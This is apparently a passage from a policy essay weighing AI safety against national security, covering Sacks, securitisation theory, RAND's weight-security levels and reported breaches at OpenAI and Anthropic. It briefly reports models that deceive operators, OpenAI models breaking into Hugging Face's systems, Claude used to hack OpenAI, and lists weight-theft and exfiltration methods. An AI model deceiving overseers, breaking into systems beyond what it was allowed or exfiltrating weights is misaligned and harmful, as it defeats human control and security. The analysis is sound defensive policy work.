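Sacks applied the test to pre-release review, in which the government examines a model before its developer makes it widely available. In May 2026, after leaving his White House post, he helped persuade Trump to postpone an executive order that would have let companies volunteer their models for review up to 90 days before release. According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Sacks feared that the review would become a licensing system in practice and slow the release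 of new models. He also worried that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Lawfare reports another concern, that slower development would give China the lead.

A voluntary review could plausibly become stricter. A company that refuses when its rivals have agreed may look reckless to customers and to officials who award contracts. Making the review compulsory would also be easier once an agency has the staff and procedures to examine models. But this argument is about what the measure might become, and almost any modest rule could become stricter. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers whose models the government hoped to review, had indicated that they favoured the voluntary system.

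Trump gave the lead over China as his reason for the postponement, but he may have had others. In Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, a source familiar with the discussions said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted", a dismissive name for people who fear an AI disaster. Someone who already opposes regulation can use the competitiveness test to reject a measure without examining what harm it would do.

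Trump signed a revised order on 2 June with a 30-day review period. MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) reported that Sacks welcomed the change because companies could now comply without delaying new models. He also stressed that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). His support for the shorter review fits the weak version of the test, since he accepted the measure once he thought it would place little burden on companies.

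His prediction about licensing soon looked much more accurate than his reassurance. The Next Web (2026) reported that by the end of June the government had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models and pressed OpenAI to limit a new model to about 20 approved partners, and that an AI executive was calling the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Sacks had worried about what a future administration might do with the voluntary system, but Trump's own administration went beyond it by using export controls.

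### Which measures pass

Protection against theft is easier to justify on competitive grounds than most safety measures, because theft directly reduces a lead. Vance, the White House and OpenAI could therefore all oppose theft while arguing for lighter regulation.

The National Security Agency used the same reasoning on 8 December 2026, after reports that it was slowing AI development. It said that foreign intelligence services were targeting AI companies' models, research and people, and that it was working with the companies to defend them. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the agency's claim that this help lets companies develop their technology "at full speed with confidence". The statement was a defense against criticism and gives no details of the help, so it is weak evidence that the work speeds up development. It is better evidence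 of how officials now justify security, since even an agency whose job is to protect secrets felt it had to deny "slowing down advances in technology".

Security measures differ in how much they burden a company, and not all of them pass the test of serving competitiveness. A secret briefing about a foreign hacking group takes up little of a company's time, but keeping researchers away from the weights or refusing to employ foreign nationals could slow its work a great deal. Hendrycks and colleagues rejected security against a superpower partly for this reason. The test favours measures that are quick to introduce and place little burden on the company, which may not be enough to stop a capable state.

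Measures against accidents are harder to justify on grounds of competitiveness, because most accidents hurt people outside the company and don't reduce its lead. Supporters can sometimes argue that a disaster would turn the public against AI and set back the whole industry, as Egan and colleagues did when they cited Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. This argument works fairly well for a catastrophe that would make headlines around the world, but not for a medical system that serves some patients slightly worse for years, because few people would notice and no company would fall behind a rival as a result.

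### What if the leading system is unsafe?

Being first is worth little if the winner cannot control what it has built. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that a country racing through fully automated AI research would probably lose control of the result. Vance did not address this possibility in his speech. He compared AI with a sabre that had belonged to Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution, and described such weapons as "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools of liberty in the right ones. Unlike a sabre, which does nothing unless someone picks it up, an AI system that escapes control is dangerous whoever built it.

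A better reply from supporters of the test is that if a careful country slows down, a less careful one may build the unsafe system first, so the danger remains. They also argue that a country that is well ahead has time to stop and test its models. The White House made a related point in the plan, where it expected the risks in American models to be "a preview" of what foreign adversaries would soon have.

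This reply is persuasive only if the leading country may give up some of its lead for safety. The strong version of the test forbids that unless the safety testing itself protects the lead, because any other testing gives rivals time to catch up. The weak version allows a delay when the danger is serious enough.

### Who pays for a stolen model?

Another objection is that companies do not bear most of the harm that stolen models cause. Suppose a criminal gang steals a model and uses it to shut down hospitals. The patients and hospitals suffer most. The developer may lose some customers, but its technical lead hardly changes, because the gang is not trying to build a better model. A company that considered only its own position would therefore spend too little on preventing this kind of theft, and so would a government that considered only the national lead.

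A company has a strong commercial reason to guard its models, which are its most valuable property, and the security that keeps out a competitor's spies will usually stop a criminal gang too. But it has no commercial reason to pay for more protection than its own losses justify. One remedy would be to make developers pay for some of the harm that others suffer from a theft. Lehane asked for something close to the opposite, with companies in OpenAI's proposed partnership receiving "liability protections", including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. A federal standard could replace those rules, but the partnership he described was purely voluntary.

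### What counts as the lead?

The test also requires some idea of how large the lead is, but the test's supporters use "lead" to mean several different things. The White House wrote of having the largest AI ecosystem. Lehane compared the abilities of American and Chinese models, but he also wanted America to be "winning diffusion", meaning getting as much of the world as possible to build on American technology. In a later submission, OpenAI (2025) tied the lead to chips, data, talent and energy.

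A definition this loose lets a company present almost anything it wants as essential to the lead. Lehane told the government that if Chinese developers could train on all the data they liked while American companies lost the right to use copyrighted material, "the race for AI is effectively over". Access to data may matter that much, but he gave no estimate of how much worse American models would become, and OpenAI had a financial interest in not paying for the material.

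Supporters could reasonably reply that governments often must act on rough estimates, and that one side can be clearly ahead even if nobody knows by exactly how much. The White House plan also asks agencies to compare the abilities of American and foreign models, and to assess how quickly rival armed forces and intelligence services are adopting AI. Those comparisons would make the test more useful, as long as officials also estimated how much delay each measure would cause.

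They would still need to decide whether to protect a lead in sales and adoption or a technical lead. A 90-day review could have delayed a model's sales and adoption by up to three months. The developer could have kept training its next model during the review, so its technical lead would probably have shrunk by much less.

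## The case for keeping AI safety separate from national security

Officials who apply the competitiveness test must choose which kind of lead to protect, but supporters of separation think no kind of lead is a good measure of safety. A model that causes a blackout or deceives its operators does the same damage whichever country is ahead, so they want people to judge safety measures in public, under ordinary laws, by the harm those measures prevent. Part of their case draws on international relations research into what happens when governments start to call a problem a security threat.

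### Securitisation theory

Securitisation theory comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of researchers at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises. They treat security as something people do with words. A couple who say "I do" at a wedding become married by saying it, and a minister who declares a threat to the nation's survival can likewise change what the government is allowed to do. Their account has four parts:

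- a securitising actor, usually someone in authority, who declares the threat
- a referent object, the thing whose survival is supposedly in danger, such as a state, an economy or a species
- an audience, such as the public or other politicians, whose agreement the actor needs
- emergency measures, which break the normal rules and which the threat is supposed to justify

Buzan and colleagues call the declaration a securitising move. It succeeds only if the audience accepts both the threat and the need for unusual measures. Until then, people can still argue about the problem and settle it through ordinary political procedures.

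The size of a danger doesn't decide whether governments treat it as a security matter. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, but governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and wars. Under the theory, a securitised threat can still be real. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* points out that a successful securitising move shows only that someone described the threat persuasively.

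The Copenhagen School usually preferred ordinary politics. According to E-International Relations, its members saw security "as a negative", a sign that normal politics had failed. Wæver's 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization* draws this view largely from Cold War Europe. Communist governments in the East treated almost any contact with the West as a danger to the state, which gave them a pretext for suppressing it. Western politicians who wanted change tried to persuade them to treat fewer things as dangers, an aim Wæver summed up as "less security, more politics". Wæver also thought that elites could easily use the security label for their own ends, because they decide when to apply it.

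The essay's environmental example is closer to AI. By the end of the 1980s, both activists and defence experts were calling environmental damage a security threat. Wæver gave several reasons to be wary of this. Polluters rarely intend the harm they do, whereas security institutions deal with opponents who want to impose their will. Armies and intelligence agencies are also badly suited to reducing pollution. And people who think in terms of "us" and "them" look for threats abroad and overlook the damage their own country does. Buzan preferred to make producers and consumers pay for environmental damage, an approach that doesn't require an enemy.

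### How far the theory fits AI

AI companies, as well as presidents and legislators, have declared AI a matter of national survival. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who told the Senate in 2023 that AI would pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to American security within two or three years. The companies know more about the technology than most officials do, which is some reason to believe them, but they also stand to gain or lose a great deal from how governments respond.

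Most of these speakers want to protect the nation, or its lead, but someone who fears losing control of AI may want to protect humanity. Whom they want to protect affects which measures seem reasonable. If a Chinese lead threatens the United States, the obvious measures are ones that hold China back. If uncontrolled AI threatens everyone, the Chinese government is in danger too and could be a partner. Hendrycks and colleagues used both ideas in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is partly why their plan combines threats of sabotage with inspections.

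The audience for security arguments includes Congress, the courts and technical experts. The Supreme Court accepted such an argument when it deferred to Congress over TikTok, but some cybersecurity experts did not accept the one about Mythos and disputed that it was unique.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) counts visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as an emergency measure resulting from successful securitisation. The June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models and the Pentagon's supply-chain dispute with the company also fit that description. The paper predicts that abstract dangers will be easier to securitise than familiar products, because people can't check the warnings against their own experience. This seems plausible for superintelligence, which nobody has seen, but it fits cyberattacks less well, since they are familiar and officials treat them as a security matter anyway.

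In other ways the theory fits AI badly. Much of American AI policy consists of voluntary testing, research grants and information sharing, which are ordinary politics. The theory also suggests that a government will take more power over an industry, but the White House mostly used the Chinese threat to justify fewer rules for AI companies. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, credits the theory with explaining how AI reached the security agenda but finds it much less helpful in explaining what governments do next. Showing that the security framing does harm therefore requires evidence about its effects.

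### How safe is safe enough?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that fear of a race with China has led people to abandon methods that engineers developed during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union.

The engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb and later on commercial nuclear power, formalised many of those methods. In his approach, technical experts estimate how likely an accident is and how many people it would harm, and society, through its elected representatives and regulators, decides how much risk it will tolerate. That decision sets a risk threshold, the level above which somebody must act. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the everyday risks people normally accept, and a design target at least a thousand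 times lower.

Engineers then work out how reliable each protective system has to be. One common scale, called Safety Integrity Levels, sets how often such a system may fail when needed. At the lowest level it may fail 1% to 10% of the time, and at the highest 0.001% to 0.01%. Suppose a reactor overheats once a year and its emergency shutdown fails once in 10,000 attempts. Overheating would then cause an accident about once in 10,000 years. If the public will accept only one in 100,000 years, the designers must improve the shutdown system or make overheating rarer. They present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting.

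Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies and AI safety organisations have kept some of these terms but changed the method. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to help set the target, whereas in traditional engineering the target comes first and people outside the company have a say in it. Other AI developers want to show that their models will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", but don't define the term or say what chance of one they would accept. Companies also rely on tests of a model's general abilities, while aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. A model's score on a set of puzzles is poor evidence of how well it will identify military targets.

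Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism" and think it leads to looser standards. Nobody can show that a system has missed a threshold that has no number. Someone who believes that falling behind China would be a disaster can also justify almost any smaller risk, including the risk of deaths, without asking the people who would bear it. They consider this dangerous and also undemocratic, because it lets engineers make a decision that Starr left to society.

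They expect the armed forces to suffer too. Militaries often use the same models as the public, so an enemy can study the public version and look for ways to corrupt the military one. Errors can also build up when several AI tools work in sequence. One tool might mistranslate an intercepted phone call, another might use the translation to suggest a target, and a third might miscount the civilians nearby. According to press reports they cite, Israel estimated numbers of civilians partly from mobile phone signals, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children who had none. The US Navy's chief information officer warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

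Khlaaf and Myers West also respond well to Vance's complaint in Paris about "hand-wringing" by pointing out that the power plants he wanted to build instead are reliable largely because engineers have worried about safety for decades.

Khlaaf and Myers West have fairly strong evidence that armed forces have used poorly tested AI. Their evidence that AI safety organisations are to blame is weaker, since a commander in a hurry may skip testing without being influenced by any company's safety framework. Numerical thresholds are also hard to apply to loss of control. Engineers can test a thousand valves to see how often one sticks, but nobody has comparable failure rates for models that deceive their operators. Khlaaf and Myers West call such behaviour speculative, which was easier to defend in April 2025 than in July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

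Khlaaf and Myers West would separate AI safety from the race with China and from companies' interests, but not from defence. They want the armed forces to apply their own long-established standards to AI, and they want legislatures, courts and the public to set the acceptable risk.

### Mutually assured deregulation

Abiri also argues on national security grounds. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month gained by moving faster does more for national security than oversight could do by reducing risk. A government that holds this belief relaxes its rules because it fears a rival, which gives the rival a reason to relax its own.

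The evidence is clearer for the United States than for China. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's AI order, calling it a threat to technological leadership, and Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than adopt European-style rules. China dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI before issuing the final version in July 2023, but it kept security assessments and political censorship. Abiri accepts that Chinese officials deliberate in secret, so he has to infer their motives from speeches and revised drafts.

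In a simple arms race, each country gains by arming, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had armed. Abiri makes the stronger claim that a country doesn't make even itself safer by deregulating. If so, a government should keep its safeguards without waiting for its rival to agree. He supports his claim by challenging three assumptions.

Abiri argues that leads in AI do not last long enough to justify giving up safeguards. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. Both gaps shrank even though American AI received almost twelve times as much private investment as Chinese AI in 2024. The scores probably exaggerate how far China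 had caught up, because the best models get similar scores once they all answer most questions correctly, and public rankings leave out internal models. Even a short lead could be decisive if AI research speeds up as much as Hendrycks and colleagues expect. And if Chinese companies caught up partly through theft or distillation, the figures are also an argument for better security.

Abiri next disputes the assumption that regulation slows developers down, arguing that good regulation can be quick. The US drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress introduced company fees and other reforms. Fixed timetables also let firms plan ahead. British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision raised 15% more funding, although firms that enter such a scheme may already be stronger.

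Abiri's most relevant example supports both sides. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot, a rival to ChatGPT, for roughly six months while they assessed it. The delay is good evidence that Chinese companies do face rules, but it was also about twice as long as the 90-day American review that Sacks opposed. Regulation can be much faster than its opponents suggest, but Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law that added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs.

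Abiri also disputes the assumption among supporters of deregulation that the country that develops advanced AI first will be safer. Abiri thinks its advantage would be brief and the risk would last, because rivals and criminals would soon have the same abilities and the safeguards would be gone. In May 2023, for instance, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly sent stock prices down. Digital labels that record where an image came from would make such fakes easier to detect, but companies have been slow to adopt them voluntarily. This example is not very persuasive, since the damage was short-lived and an American labelling law would not bind a foreign propagandist with an open-weight model. The argument is stronger for biological weapons, because mandatory screening of DNA orders could stop an attacker no matter which country's model had helped with the design.

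These arguments mainly weaken the strong version of the competitiveness test, which counts only harms that affect the lead. They barely weaken the case for integration, because Abiri wants regulation partly for the sake of national security.

### Harms without an enemy

A government that treats AI as a security matter may overlook accidents, even if it is not racing anyone. The Center for AI Policy raised this worry when Britain's AI Security Institute took its new name and narrower remit. The Center compared a policy that covers only misuse to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane "and only worrying about who the pilot is". It was more concerned about malfunctions in water systems, electricity grids and financial markets than about bias, which Britain had explicitly excluded.

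Suppose an electricity company uses an AI system to balance supply and demand. The system misjudges a rare winter storm and cuts off power to a city. Intelligence agencies cannot help much, because nobody attacked the grid. The city would have benefited from tests under extreme conditions, a rule requiring companies to report near misses, and a person with the authority to override the system. Afterwards, residents would need a way to claim compensation. An agency that gets its budget by warning about foreign threats has little reason to work on any of this.

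Loss of control is harder to separate from national security. A model that works against its developers is a little like an enemy, so security officials may take it seriously. But the model is the country's own product, and an official who looks for threats abroad will worry about Chinese models even if an American model is more capable and therefore more dangerous. Wæver's warning about pollution applies here.

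It is less clear how often governments neglect such harms. An institute's new name and mission statement are weak evidence of what its researchers do every day. A government can also leave accidents to the agencies that already regulate electricity or medicine, if it gives them enough money and expertise.

### Secrecy and rivalry

Outsiders find it harder to check an AI system once it becomes a security matter. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that companies keep their methods secret for commercial reasons and armed forces classify how they use the systems, so independent experts may see neither. For example, the public learned from a senator and an unnamed official that Mythos had been tested on classified systems, and their accounts differ on whether the model broke in.

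Some of this secrecy is necessary, since a published list of flaws would help attackers. Guarding model weights is also fairly compatible with outside scrutiny. A company can keep the weights on a few protected servers and still let independent researchers test the model, though some kinds of research need access to the weights. Classifying the results of safety tests harms scrutiny more, because people outside government then cannot tell whether officials are hiding a dangerous flaw or an embarrassing one.

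Rivalry may also obstruct international agreements. Abiri notes that the only binding commitment countries made at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023 was to meet again, and that the G7's scheme for reporting AI risks is voluntary. He blames the idea of a race, which makes each power fear limits that would restrain it more than its rival. That is probably part of the reason, but governments sign vague declarations on many subjects, and in 2023 few people could have said what the limits should be.

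A security framing doesn't rule out agreement, as Cold War arms control shows. Wæver describes how West German leaders first reassured the Eastern governments that they would not try to overturn the existing order. This removed some of the excuses for treating every contact as a threat and made wider exchanges possible. An AI equivalent might start with shared testing methods or accident warnings and leave limits on the most advanced models until later. This approach would be slow, which is a serious drawback if the technology is moving fast.

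### The reply from supporters of integration

Supporters of integration can accept much of this and still think separation would achieve less. Their main reply is that a narrow safety policy with political support is better than a broad one without it. Suppose a broad safety law would prevent ten serious accidents but has a 10% chance of passing, while a narrow security law would prevent four and has a 60% chance. On average, the broad law would prevent one accident and the narrow law 2.4.

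The Copenhagen School recognised an advantage in treating an issue as a matter of national security. Wæver quotes Buzan's remark that national security has "enormous power as an instrument of social and political mobilization". According to Critical Legal Thinking, some critics of the school want governments to treat climate change as a security issue for this reason, because they think ordinary politics has not responded adequately to the danger. People who believe that AI could kill millions can make the same argument about AI. Keeping AI safety separate from national security might keep the discussion open and democratic but fail to produce any protection in time.

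The reply is strongest on theft. Supporters of separation can favour guarding model weights without appealing to national security. A regulator could decide which attackers a company must resist and what yearly chance of theft the public will accept, then demand evidence that the company meets this standard, much as Starr's approach would suggest. But the regulator would struggle to set a sensible standard without the intelligence agencies' knowledge of foreign hackers.

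The reply is weaker on accidents. The narrow law may be a poor compromise if the six accidents it leaves out include the worst ones, or if officials misuse the powers it gives them. Much also depends on whether it gives safety experts a foothold in government, from which they could argue for wider rules, or leads politicians to decide that they have dealt with AI safety and move on. Supporters of integration sometimes suggest that other agencies can deal with ordinary harms, but the White House's review of past consumer-protection investigations suggests that those agencies may also be under pressure.

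### The facts in dispute

Four factual questions divide supporters of integration, the competitiveness test and separation. The first is how exposed AI companies are to theft, because the case for integration is strongest if companies cannot keep out foreign spies without a government's help. The second is whether secrecy keeps capabilities from spreading. If rivals can catch up within months through open-weight models, distillation or their own research, guarding a model protects only a short lead and gives developers little extra time for safety work. The third is how much security measures slow research. This matters most under the competitiveness test, which a measure would fail if the delay were longer than the lead it preserved. The fourth, which divides supporters of integration and separation, is which measures governments will support if they treat AI safety as a security issue.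 If they also pay for accident testing and research on loss of control, starting with a narrow focus looks worthwhile, but if they pay only for defences against foreign enemies, supporters of separation are right to worry.

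## How well the leading companies can protect their models from theft

No leading AI company can reliably protect its models from the most capable foreign intelligence services, and Anthropic has said so about itself and its competitors. Security reviews that became public in December 2026 suggest that OpenAI's and Anthropic's protections may also fall slightly short against criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Intruders and insiders have taken documents, messages and login details from AI companies, but no state has been publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights.

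### RAND's scale

People who argue about this mostly use the five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 RAND study. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
- misusing login details that belong to someone else
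- undermining the system that controls access
- getting round the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, among which RAND counted distillation, although it produces an imitation of a model and not a copy
- unusual access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- physical intrusion
- attacks through suppliers
- recruiting, bribing or threatening people who work for the company

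Attackers have already used the great majority of these methods against other kinds of computer systems. RAND also included a few state methods for which its only evidence was the word of several experts.

The experts then scored how feasible each method was for attackers of different strengths. They assumed a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security, so a company that faces many operations is in more danger than each score suggests. If 20 independent operations each had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against those eight methods.

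RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation, and defined a security level to match each class.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Typical protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | A second proof of identity at login; a log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, never on staff laptops; security reviews by outsiders |
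| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and disgruntled employees | Approval from more than one person for sensitive access; software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; processors that shield the weights even during use |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | Weights on a network with no outside connection, except for copies that serve customers; hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources |

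The limit on outgoing data, for example, gives the security team far more time to notice a theft. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them out in just over half an hour at a gigabyte per second, but would need 23 days at a megabyte per second. Answers to customers are tiny by comparison, so in principle the company can slow a thief down without slowing its service much. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and cost little, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate use.

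Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it, because strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent network security can still have its weights stolen by an employee or from an overlooked copy. Experts with very different views on other questions agreed that insiders were a major risk, but they disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

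RAND found broad agreement among experts on what SL1 and SL2 require, but much less on SL4 and SL5. A few experts thought the SL3 protections would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could significantly hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND cautiously defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such operations. In 2024 it said that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

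### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser whom RAND had consulted for its 2024 study, thought the companies could do much more and should be required to.

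Accounts of the rating differ slightly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) also places the companies "at or just below" SL3, but Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) places both below it. The difference matters because SL3 is the level meant to stop criminals and insiders. A company at SL3 is still vulnerable to foreign states, and one below it may also be vulnerable to its own staff, although it might lack only one or two of the many measures SL3 requires.

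Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems when making the assessments. This is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, because outsiders could easily miss undisclosed protections, though they could just as easily miss flaws. The objection is a weak response to the main finding, that neither company can reliably stop a capable state, because Anthropic had already said the same thing.

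In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a close reading by a security writer, describes the report's appendix on protecting model weights. Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies. It considers sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with states that combine several software flaws the makers don't yet know about. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. It presumably knows its own systems far better than its competitors', so its claim about itself is more reliable than its claim about them.

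Anthropic's stated security aims exclude sophisticated insiders. Its safety policy defines these as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. They are the people best placed to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover disgruntled employees, so this exclusion fits Rosen's view that Anthropic does not fully meet SL3. The comparison is rough because Anthropic and RAND define their categories differently.

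Anthropic listed ten protections for its weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access, physical security keys, a ban on running unapproved programs, and automated monitoring for unusual activity. In RAND's scheme, security keys belong to SL2, approval by several people to SL3, and a strict list of permitted programs to SL4. A company can therefore have some fairly advanced protections and still get a low rating if it lacks one basic item. A single number also doesn't show which item is missing, though that would matter most to an attacker.

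The company expects protecting its models from theft to become harder, for three reasons. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose own security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. AI models are improving faster than defences, so attackers gain better tools. And as companies make it harder to misuse or distil their models through ordinary accounts, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. The last reason seems right about criminals, who will take whichever route is easiest, but a state that wants to run a model in secret would want the weights anyway.

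The ratings only partly support the argument, made by supporters of integration, that companies need a government's help. A company can buy most SL3 protections or impose them on its own staff, so the lack of an intelligence agency's help doesn't explain why it hasn't finished them. The argument is much stronger for SL4 and SL5, because the security team needs experience of how intelligence services operate, which few people outside government have.

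Government help does not guarantee security either. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. States also benefit from scale. By 2011, American spy agencies were carrying out 231 offensive cyber operations a year, according to press reports that RAND cites, and an agency that has developed a way into one target can often reuse it on others at little extra cost.

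### What intruders have reached

In September 2026 a small Indian security firm called Hacktron AI announced that it had broken into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) reported that in less than 72 hours the researchers accessed an employee's ChatGPT account, a discussion forum, and data on where OpenAI stored and managed its source code. They then told OpenAI, which responded promptly and paid them a reward for reporting the flaws.

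Three people carried out the break-in, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). If three researchers can do this in a few days, a state agency with hundreds of staff presumably can too. But nobody reported that they reached any weights, and a company with decent security keeps those on separate, better guarded systems. The break-in is stronger evidence of the risk to know-how than of the risk to weights, since source code contains a lot of know-how. It also counts slightly in OpenAI's favour. RAND's SL2 includes programmes that reward outsiders for finding flaws, and OpenAI's found a serious flaw before an enemy used it, as far as anyone knows.

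The use of Claude raises a separate worry that existing protections will stop fewer attackers. RAND matched its lists of protections to the attackers of 2024, but AI tools may now let a small group do what once took a large one. Defenders have the same tools, however, and a company can search its own systems for weaknesses with full access and without breaking the law.

Earlier in the year, criminals infected two OpenAI employees' devices as part of a wider campaign against software that many companies share, according to *OpenAI caught in TanStack npm supply chain chaos* (2026). They stole login details, and OpenAI had to replace the digital certificates that prove its desktop programs are genuine. OpenAI said the attackers had not reached customer data or the systems that run its products. The campaign does not seem to have been aimed at AI models, which is a little alarming, because attackers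 who apparently weren't looking for OpenAI specifically still got onto its employees' machines.

In Anthropic's most relevant incident, a few contractors at its data-labelling suppliers, whose workers rate and correct models' answers, obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this in April 2026. The models included Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors had access for several weeks and could use Mythos Preview for about two of them. Nobody took weights or customer data, or broke into the company's core networks.

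The contractors could use the model only on Anthropic's computers, and Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. If they had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the model. The incident is a fairly good argument for protecting weights much more strongly than ordinary access, as Anthropic seems to have done. However, the company found out from an outside tip, which is less reassuring.

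### Spies and insiders

Former officials have told Congress that foreign spies are targeting AI companies. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that anyone working for China's Ministry of State Security today would be "looking at frontier model companies". H. R. McMaster, national security adviser in President Trump's first term, said that the fight against terrorism after the September 2001 attacks had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies inside American firms. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that the White House has told security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but has not set up a dedicated counter-espionage programme like the one for quantum technology.

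The witnesses gave good reasons to think China wants the models, and American officials have accused it of stealing other secrets, notably data on military aircraft. In Defense One's account, none of the witnesses named a case of stolen model weights. They may know of cases they cannot discuss in public, but a listener cannot tell whether they do.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, later gave the same committee a more dramatic warning in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*. He imagined a crisis over Taiwan in which China uses a model stolen from an American company to knock US forces offline. He said that pieces of each part of this scenario had already happened, but his example of actual theft from an AI company was a case about documents.

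That case concerned Linwei (Leon) Ding, a former Google engineer whom prosecutors charged in 2024. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to Feith, Ding took over 2,000 pages of confidential material about AI while secretly setting up a company in China. Under American law, economic espionage means stealing trade secrets with the intention or knowledge that this will benefit a foreign government, but prosecutors don't have to prove that a foreign intelligence service planned the theft.

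Ding's conviction is strong evidence that an insider at a rich and careful company could take a great deal of know-how, but weak evidence about whether one could take model weights. Two thousand pages of plain text come to roughly six megabytes, and a one-terabyte model is more than 100,000 times larger. A system that raises the alarm when somebody copies a terabyte would not detect the copying of Ding's documents. The theft of know-how also matters, but it is a separate problem that needs separate protections.

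Prosecutions are also a skewed sample of thieves. Only those whom investigators identify and arrest end up in court, so employees who live in the United States will appear there far more often than hackers in Beijing.

Feith compares the AI companies with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Soviet spies infiltrated it even though it was secret, isolated and under government control. He concludes that today's companies, whose staff travel, publish and change jobs, are much more exposed. He is surely right, but the comparison also casts doubt on whether putting the government in charge would solve the problem. He makes the more modest proposal that the government share secret intelligence and help vet staff while the companies meet serious standards of their own.

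### What outsiders can check

There is no official SL3 certification. RAND described its lists of protections as guidance, not an enforced standard, and experts can disagree about whether a given system meets them. Customers, legislators and rival governments mostly have to rely on what companies say about their own security.

Anthropic says quite a lot about its security, but the public version of its August report omits some important details. According to rud.is, the company attached caveats to six of its ten protections for model weights, then redacted the caveats without indicating which six protections they apply to. Anthropic has a decent reason to withhold these exceptions, since a list of them would be very useful to a thief. But without that list, readers cannot tell whether the exceptions are trivial.

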